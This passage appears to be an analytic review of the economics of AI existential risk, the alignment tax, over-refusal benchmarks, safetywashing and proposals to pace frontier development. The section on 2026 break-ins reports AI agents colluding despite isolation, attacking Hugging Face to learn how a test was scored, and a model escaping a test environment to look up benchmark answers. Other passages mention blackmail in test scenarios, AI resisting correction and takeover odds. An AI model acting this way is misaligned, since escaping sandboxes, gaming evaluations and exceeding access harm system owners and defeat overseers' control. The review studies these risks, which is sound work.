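| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a curvature of 2, growth alone justifies only a small risk of extinction. In the model's units, the future is worth 325 without AI and about 342 with 10% growth, so the planner should accept a risk of at most 1 − 325/342, or about 5%. Even infinite consumption would raise the total only to 350, because well-being has a ceiling that ordinary growth is already approaching.

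If AI also halves mortality, the future is worth 458, and the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Nearly all of the increase comes from longer lives, since halving mortality without any extra growth would give 438 and justify a risk of about 26%. Jones says mortality reductions are "in the same units" as extinction risk, so their value isn't capped the way the value of extra consumption is. The case for taking large risks with AI therefore rests mostly on medicine, as it did for Bostrom.

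If AI doesn't lower mortality, a planner who discounts the future less accepts less extinction risk, because the lost future counts for more. With infinite consumption and a curvature of 2, the limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI halves mortality, the limit instead rises from 30% to 91%. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and a patient planner gives enormous weight to the extra people. He shows that the limit can be high even without permanent population growth. If the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespan, a planner who doesn't discount would still risk up to 50%.

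These results assume that mortality never falls without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve it in 50 years anyway, Jones's formula gives a limit of about 20% instead of 29% in the case with 10% growth. For the patient planner, the limit falls from 91% to about 22%. The limits are lower because waiting 50 years for better medicine is a much smaller loss than never getting it.

### Tolerable risk under an AI takeover

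*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers an AI that can do all human work and takes over society's main decisions. Growiec and Prettner argue that growth can become explosive only with such a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Growth would then rise from 1.75% to perhaps 30% a year. Extinction could follow if the AI's goals were wrong from the start, or if they were right at first but the AI resisted correction when circumstances changed. The chance of extinction is about 19% if there is a 50% chance that the AI arrives, a 50% chance that it then takes over, a 50% chance that its initial goals are wrong and, if they are right, a 50% chance that it resists correction.

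With a curvature of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, their planner accepts far less than that:

- An immediate risk of extinction must be no higher than 0.28%.
- If extinction is certain to come eventually, it must be at least 196 years away.
- If an AI that resists correction would cause extinction after 50 years, the chance of getting such an AI must be no higher than about 1.2%, even when the immediate risk is only 0.003%.
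- If the hazard rate keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never builds the AI.

The first limit is much stricter than Jones's, mainly because of how Growiec and Prettner set the value of life. Their results correspond to present consumption being about 47,000 times the level at which life stops being worth living. At a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six for Jones. The last column below repeats their calculation with a value of six.

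| Curvature | Tolerable immediate risk, as published | With a year of life worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

The claim that society should reject all but tiny risks therefore depends on valuing life far more than people appear to value their own. Even so, with a curvature above 1, the corrected limits on acceptable risk are lower than the risk many AI researchers and executives estimate.

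### How much to spend on safety

A planner can also pay to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease with a mortality of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the annual GDP per person of $85,000.

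In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, and then face a single extinction risk. The baseline risk is 1%, and safety spending can lower it to no less than 0.5%. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%, with diminishing returns after that. Jones counts only people already alive. He finds that they should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

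| Assumption changed | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count as much as one more present population | 29.5% |

Jones also drew the uncertain inputs at random 10 million times, with extinction risks between 0% and 2%. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the draws it was best to spend nothing, usually because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it, while in 65% it was best to spend at least 1% of GDP.

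In the baseline, however, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The March 2025 draft appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but the cost of safety in decades. With both measured in years, its equations imply no spending at a 1% risk, 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. A survey that Jones cites found a median estimate of existential risk of 5% or 10% among AI researchers, depending on the question. His case for very large spending holds at those estimates, but not in his own baseline.

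The effectiveness of the first dollars matters most near that threshold. In the model, spending the first 1% of a year's GDP removes only about 0.7% of the removable risk. If early projects remove more than about 2.4 times as much risk per dollar, some spending is worthwhile even at a 1% risk. Early projects could plausibly be that effective while the field is small. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that about $50 million was spent worldwide on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, and that only about 400 people were working on alignment in 2022.

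In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner with logarithmic utility whose economy grows 30% a year would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. An economy growing that fast makes up a loss of this size in about seven years, so the planner is in effect accepting a seven-year delay in becoming rich. The figure is a poor guide to how much consumption a society could give up before that growth begins.

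### Growing out of danger

Jones's first model assumes that stopping AI is safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) instead assumes that dangerous technology already exists. Faster growth can then raise the risk for some years but still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

The simplest reason faster growth could lower the total risk is that humanity would spend less time in danger. Suppose technology must pass through a 50-year stage before it becomes safe, with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe for each year spent in it. The total risk is then about 9.5%. Doubling the speed shortens the stage to 25 years and cuts the risk to about 4.9%. If humanity stops halfway, the yearly risk continues forever and a catastrophe is eventually certain. If technology never becomes safe, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, although faster growth may bring it sooner.

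Growing wealth is a reason to expect safety to improve. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, new technology always raises the hazard unless people give up some consumption to reduce it. A poor society gives up nothing. As it grows richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so it gives up some consumption for stricter rules and better protection, and the hazard eventually falls. They call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", similar to the path of pollution in some models of economic development. Expecting faster growth can also make people more careful now, because they have a better future to protect.

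This requires a curvature above 1. Otherwise, people's desire for more consumption stays so strong that the hazard doesn't fall fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain in the long run. As technology advances, it must also be possible to reduce the hazard without reducing consumption.

In their numerical example, the economy grows at 2% a year, and the annual risk of catastrophe is now about 0.1% and peaks in about 25 years. Humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. Jumping ahead by ten years of growth raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. Judged on survival alone, a safety measure that set growth back ten years would therefore be worthwhile if the measure itself raised the chance by more than about one percentage point.

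With step hazard, faster progress may raise or lower risk. If the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power *z*, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^*z*. It also halves the time needed for a given set of advances, so it multiplies their total risk by 2^*z* / 2.

| *z* | Yearly hazard at double speed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (state hazard only) | Unchanged | Halves |
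| 1 | Doubles | Unchanged |
| 2 | Quadruples | Doubles |

A value of 1 means that each experiment is equally dangerous whether alone or alongside others. A higher value would fit AI if hurried developers learned less from one model before training the next. Even then, good policy can make acceleration safer, especially when one precaution protects against many experiments, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does. Protective equipment lacks this advantage because every laboratory needs its own. A newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), states in its abstract that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". A passage from that version in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that this rate can be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments.

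A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about an early draft, objects that if growth stopped for 1,000 years, the danger should fall almost to zero because nobody would invent dangerous new technologies. The objection is right if nearly all the danger is step hazard, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that complete stagnation would then be safest. But a halt would leave the state hazard in place.

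The argument also concerns progress in all technologies together. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, protective measures improve at a fixed pace, and speeding up only the dangerous technology can reduce a positive chance of long-run survival to zero. This seriously limits how the argument applies to AI policy, since a company that trains models faster doesn't automatically speed up vaccines, security or safety research to match. The wealth effect may also come too late. In their example, the hazard starts to fall only after about 25 years of ordinary growth, while many forecasts put AI capable of doing all human work well within that time. Their case is stronger for general prosperity and protective technology than for speeding up frontier AI. It also isn't a case against regulation, since growth lowers the hazard partly by bringing stricter rules sooner.

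### The planner, the odds and the value of survival

All these models assume that someone decides by weighing the harms and benefits to everybody. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes Carl Shulman's objection that the early draft treats policy on existential risk as a collective decision by the whole world. Real developers would not bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, and those with rivals may not be free to wait. Growiec and Prettner add that a few executives or political leaders may decide for everyone, and that their careers suggest an unusual appetite for risk. In their published table, lowering the curvature from 1.5 to 1 raises the tolerable risk from 0.28% to 45%, so the tolerable risk depends heavily on whose preferences are used.

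Jones also assumes that the planner knows the odds, which nobody does. If Jones's planner with logarithmic utility thinks that yearly risks of 1% and 2% are equally likely, the best plan is to use AI for about 7.5 years, rather than 40 years or none. This calculation ignores the chance to learn along the way. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study problems with that kind of learning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). According to Jones's summary, they show that it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and costs if the costs are irreversible. Extinction is irreversible, so waiting for better information has a value that Jones's fixed odds leave out.

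Expertise hasn't settled the size of the extinction risk from engineered pandemics either. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) weighs the benefits of faster science against that danger, using forecasts from a tournament in which subject experts debated superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting short-term events. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, faster science is a mistake on the experts' figures if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, that threshold is vastly higher. Whether faster science is a mistake therefore depends on both the forecast and the value of the future, and economics can't supply either.

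A lower discount rate can also raise or lower the tolerable risk, depending on the curvature of utility. In Growiec and Prettner's case of immediate extinction with 30% growth, lowering the rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the tolerable risk from 34% to 88% under logarithmic utility, because the gains from growth continue without limit. With a curvature of 1.5, the same change lowers the tolerable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%, because the gains soon level off while extinction still destroys the whole future.

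Finally, the models base the value of humanity's survival on what individuals will pay to avoid small risks of death. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, the same equivalence that one of Bostrom's critics attacked with the example of a lottery. Jones acknowledges that many people would reject this equivalence, and that their view would lower the acceptable risk. If the planner counts the end of humanity as a further loss, equal to the whole value of the future with AI, the highest acceptable risk in Jones's case with a curvature of 2 and 10% growth falls from 4.9% to 2.4%.

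## Whether safer AI systems are more useful or less

A company that sells an AI model faces the planner's choice on a smaller scale, because training a model to be safer can change how well it does everything else. If the model gets worse, the developer pays an alignment tax. If it gets better, Anthropic's researchers speak of an alignment bonus. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on AI models that reason step by step, defines the tax on reasoning as the drop in a model's score:

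tax = score before safety training − score after it,

or zero if the score does not fall. The size of the tax therefore depends on which abilities a developer tests and on how the developer trains the model.

### Early taxes and bonuses

The first measurements were encouraging. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues gave Anthropic's language models a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 invented conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt made small models worse at tasks such as writing code, presumably because it confused them, but the largest models did about as well with it as without it.

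OpenAI went further and retrained its model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how contractors wrote examples of good answers and then ranked the model's own answers from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, and trained GPT-3 to write answers that the second model scored highly. Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a small version of InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. In tasks such as summarizing, where a model should use only the text in front of it, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

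InstructGPT also lost some ability on standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI greatly reduced the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training. Ouyang and colleagues thought this mattered because developers might not adopt an alignment method that made models much less capable. But much of what they called alignment was obedience, which customers want anyway. InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions too, and when users told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

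Anthropic then trained for harmlessness as well. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the training severely reduced small models' performance. They gave "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether such training reduces a large model's abilities. Large models improved on tasks that came without worked examples and did as well as before on tasks that came with them. Models that already specialized in code became better at programming.

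The experiments did show a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A scoring model trained only on people's judgments of helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the more harmless answer, and the reverse was also true. Training on both kinds of judgment eased the conflict, and larger models handled the mixture better.

### Reasoning models

GPT-3 and its contemporaries were awkward to use before this training, so it could improve them a great deal. Later models have more abilities that it could weaken. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a model that other researchers had trained to reason at length. It had 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. They trained it to refuse harmful requests in two versions. One paired every refusal with the same few words of reasoning, and the other used long chains of reasoning that ended in a refusal.

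| Stage of training | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With reasoned refusals added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model more capable and much less safe. Training it afterwards on short refusals lowered its accuracy by about half a percentage point for each percentage point drop in harmful answers, while training it on reasoned refusals lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a point. The short refusals left the model worse at reasoning than it was before the reasoning training, possibly because it had learned to stop reasoning as well as to refuse.

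Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their other results make that doubtful. In a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, training on reasoned refusals lowered harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1% and reduced the score on a science test by one percentage point, or about two questions. A third model lost eight points on the same test, and its harmful answers rose slightly. The training was also crude, using 1,000 examples and taking 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, far less effort than a company would put into a product.

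Several groups have tried to reduce the safety tax. One method in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning and trains the rest for safety. *SAVeR²* proposes training on examples of moderate difficulty, with rewards that can be checked automatically. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training lowers performance less when the examples resemble the model's own writing. This would explain the small loss in the DeepSeek model, since a related model wrote the examples. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of this research, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall when the other rises.

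A small average loss can include a large loss on one task. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), training a model on people's preferred answers lowered its score by 0.55 points on extracting information from text, 3.5 points on producing structured data, and 30 points on a task that required a single label from a fixed list. The preferred answers were mostly long, so the model probably learned to write long answers even when the task called for one label. The experimenters had set a limit of five points in advance, and the loss on the labeling task exceeded it in all eight training runs. Someone chatting with such a model might not notice the loss, but a company using it to sort customers' emails would have to replace it.

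### Needless refusals

A model that refuses every request gives no harmful answers and no useful ones. Some safety tests nevertheless reward excessive suspicion. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to pick out unsafe behavior in records of what AI agents did. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A model that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time. R-Judge combines these two figures into a single score,

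2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69,

which beats five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested.

A model with no safeguards would get a perfect score on a test that only counted refusals of legitimate requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) therefore gives 19 models a main set of 141 prompts about biological research and a separate set of 15 requests that they should refuse. A good model would do so while still answering legitimate researchers.

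Wang and colleagues also checked whether models that do less harm raise more false alarms. In their first seven models this seemed to be true, with a correlation of −0.64 between avoiding harmful tasks and correctly recognizing harmless records. Across 18 models the correlation was close to zero. OpenAI's o3-mini wrongly flagged only 3% of harmless records and also did fairly well at avoiding harmful tasks. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B did even less harm but flagged 96% of harmless records. The test gives credit for failing at a harmful task as well as for refusing it, so Llama may have done little harm because it was too weak to finish the tasks.

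### Removing dangerous knowledge from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Training a model to refuse leaves its dangerous knowledge in place. A developer can instead keep some of that knowledge out of the training data, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026. Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and train it further, and Moonshot cannot recall it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in later training. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

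Moonshot tested the effect by asking models to exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (rival open model) | 85.7% |

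The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed but erased only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. NIST, the US standards agency, had already found K3 better at such tasks than the strongest open-weight model of June 2026. The removal improved safety even less because attackers could use DeepSeek's model instead.

Ordinary users appear to lose little. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the released model scored 65.7%, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2%). By December it led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Measuring the loss would require a coding score for the version that kept the security data, which neither Maier nor Constantin gives. Most of the loss probably falls on security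 teams. Moonshot defends open models partly on the grounds that they help such teams check old code, and a model worse at exploiting flaws is likely to be worse at finding them for defenders.

### Safetywashing

Safety scores can rise even when a developer has done no separate safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) define the term as presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score for each model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their rankings on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other. For comparison, the capability tests had an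 average correlation of about 0.68.

| Benchmark (a higher score is safer) | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
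| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability, sometimes because of the formula used to score them. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Many researchers measure calibration with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the actual outcome, so lower is better. If one perfectly calibrated model is always 60% confident and another is always 90% confident, their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. The second looks better calibrated only because it is right more often. In chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.96 between the Brier score and accuracy, but only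 0.20 between accuracy and a measure that isolates calibration.

An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions because it knows more is still more truthful. But its developer would probably have got the same improvement by building a stronger model for other reasons, so the score is poor evidence that the developer took extra care. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to focus on problems that will remain, or get worse, as models grow.

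Later studies support the general point but not a fixed list of good and bad benchmarks. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models turn to dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety. Wang and colleagues found that R-Judge scores correlated strongly with models' knowledge under one scoring rule and hardly at all under another. In their tests, more knowledgeable models did better at customer service tasks but were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that benchmarks with the same safety label often rank models differently, perhaps because one label covers several properties. A single safety score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is safe or how much usefulness it loses by being made safer.

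### Which safety work pays for itself

Safety work tends to pay for itself when the customer would suffer from a failure. Businesses want models that follow instructions, don't invent facts and don't give data to a stranger who has hidden a command in an email. Moonshot says it cut false claims from 23.4% to 8.3% on its own deliberately difficult test, an improvement it can advertise.

Refusing to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon protects people other than the customer, who gains nothing directly and loses something whenever the model mistakenly refuses a legitimate request. More capable models also have more dangerous knowledge, so training them to refuse becomes more necessary as they improve. Sycophancy harms the users themselves, but flattery may also keep them coming back. Preventing a loss of control over AI would mostly benefit people who are not customers of the company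 that paid for the work.

### The trust argument

Companies might still profit from protecting strangers if the public would otherwise turn against AI. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the White House in September 2026 that "safety is how trust is earned", as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

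1. Without more safety work, AI will fail in ways that people notice.
2. These failures will make people trust AI less.
3. People, companies and governments that trust AI less will use it less or restrict it.
4. Safety work prevents more lost adoption than it causes through its own delay.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how long the safety work takes and how much delay it prevents. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an accident that would set adoption back by ten years. Halving that chance saves one year on average. Safety work that achieves this therefore brings AI's benefits forward if it takes six months, but postpones them if it takes two years.

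Surveys cast doubt on the third premise. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth of respondents regularly used AI without being willing to trust it. In countries also surveyed in 2022, trust had fallen while use had grown. People in emerging economies trusted and used AI more than people in rich countries, which fits the argument, but a survey taken at one time cannot show whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust. Respondents may also use a chatbot to draft an email but refuse to let AI diagnose an illness, where trust would matter more.

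Wiaterek and Perlo (2025), in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, make the trust argument for developing countries. They call the choice between safety and innovation a false dichotomy and argue that people will adopt AI only if they trust it. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) give examples in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*. The Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines cost over $2 billion and never operated, which they blame on a failure to consider local risks. They praise the International Atomic Energy Agency for building safety standards into its help for countries that adopt nuclear technology. Their main success story is M-PESA, a Kenyan service for sending money by phone, which they say spread because institutional backing and strong security reassured its users.

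These cases are weaker evidence than they look. The Philippine government abandoned the Bataan plant in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster and the fall of the president who had ordered it, amid allegations of corruption. Kenya's central bank let M-PESA start in 2007, before the country had a law on mobile payments, so supporters of light regulation cite it too. Wiaterek and colleagues also write that public trust in AI is already high in developing countries because people see its benefits. If so, usefulness can produce trust without much safety work.

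Their argument about losses is stronger. They report that a ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies in 2022 cost Costa Rica about 2.4% of its yearly GDP. A country that prevents an attack of this size is better off even if nobody's trust in technology changes. They also say cybercrime cost Africa 10% of its GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021, but this cannot be right because the continent's GDP is in the trillions.

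### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a common example of a technology that lost the public's trust, and Germany is the clearest case. In 2010 its government decided to let the country's reactors run longer. After a tsunami caused the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the same government shut eight of its 17 reactors and set dates for closing the rest. The last three closed in 2023. The accident changed what German voters and politicians would accept, although it had not made any German reactor more dangerous. However, Germany already had a strong antinuclear movement, and an earlier government had planned to phase out the reactors.

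In the United States, the causal claim is much weaker. Orders for reactors had collapsed in the mid-1970s, before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. Utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. The accident is often blamed for ending the construction boom, but it probably deepened a decline that had already begun. Regulators then imposed stricter rules, which raised the cost of plants under construction, and opponents of regulation see this as a warning about safety rules. Both the accident and the rules may be to blame, because an accident can provoke rules that cost more than the precautions that would have prevented it.

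### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks carried out the attack on Hugging Face that worried Amodei. The evaluation organization METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar intrusions. According to Constantin, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

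The break-ins led to legal and political trouble. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House, by contrast, settled for an accord under which the companies largely police themselves.

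Customers and investors were less troubled. OpenAI said in late September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with more than 800 million for ChatGPT alone a year earlier. It was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but its initial public offering in November was the largest on record, and the company was valued at about $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. The evidence from revenue is less clear. Fortune described OpenAI's revenue growth rate in December as reportedly stagnating, but competition could explain that just as well as distrust.

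So far the failures have led to lawsuits and official scrutiny but no visible loss of users. They are a mild test of the trust argument, because the break-ins harmed few ordinary users directly. The incidents also involved most of the leading companies, so a worried customer had no obviously safer rival to choose. Use might have grown faster without them, and lawsuits take years. The failures have already had one commercial effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its own public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Germany's experience suggests that any larger penalty may come from governments after a more frightening accident, and that it could fall on careful companies as well as the one responsible.

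## What slowing down or reordering development would buy

Delaying AI development is worthwhile only if people use the extra time to make AI safer. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) names three things that safe development needs: progress on safety, the ability to judge how dangerous a system is, and the ability to hold development back when necessary. Holding back is useful mainly because it gives the other two time to improve. People disagree about how much they would improve, and about whether developers should slow all frontier AI or build some kinds before others.

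### The 2023 pause and pacing in 2026

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because researchers could have done little with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or hacking, so studying them would have taught researchers little about how to prevent such behavior.

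He now favors slowing down because current models can teach researchers a lot about how AI goes wrong. He also says that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026, and that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. He believes the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities and they spent that time on alignment.

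His first point has some historical support. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) writes that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory instead, with what she considers poor results. She concludes that alignment research may be unable to flourish while capability research is paused. But her example shows only that researchers need capable models, which they now have, and not that they need a stronger one every few months.

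Amodei's account of 2023 also leaves out work that didn't require a more capable model to study. Companies could have improved their security, and governments could have written rules and trained inspectors. He himself gives public deliberation as a reason to slow down now. His argument about research could also justify delaying a slowdown again, since researchers will probably learn more from next year's models than from this year's.

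*The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. Other critics want AI development to stop entirely. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares it to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that the driver should stop because slowing to 50 km/h would not remove the danger.

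Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that a year or two is enough to reduce the risk to a very low level. He thinks it would take many years, even if AI speeds up safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful developers can make the risk very small. He accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but this is weak evidence about systems much more capable than people.

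In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a different objection. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but says the industry can't be relied on to restrain itself. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

### The AI Futures Project's options

"Pacing" is popular partly because it is vague. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers it to a pause because governments could adjust the speed of development to what institutions can handle, but he warns that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. The most detailed answers come from the nonprofit research group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. The group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

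The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes four options for what the US government could do before any international agreement.

| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | It leaves none for safety research, and companies could prepare training data for later |
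| Minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research | It adds most of the extra time before AI becomes very dangerous |
| Older models for AI research | Companies may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Inspectors must recognize when a model is helping with AI research |
| Risk limit | Each company may cause at most a 1% existential risk per month | Assessors must estimate a risk that nobody can measure directly |

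A company might relabel capability research as safety research to meet the 25% minimum. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results of the research they count toward that minimum, with limited exceptions. A company that used this research to improve its products would pay the full cost and give the benefits to its competitors. But full publication could discourage researchers from testing their ideas on the company's best, secret algorithms.

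In the group's example of the risk limit, AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Under the risk limit, that chance would fall to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. These numbers are judgments that the group gives only "for the sake of example". Other forecasters are less pessimistic. In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%.

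The numbers are also only roughly consistent. If each of three companies caused a 1% risk every month, the total would reach 40% after about 17 months. Over a slower takeoff of 30 months, it would reach about 60%. To keep the total at 40% over those 30 months, each company's risk would have to average about 0.6% a month.

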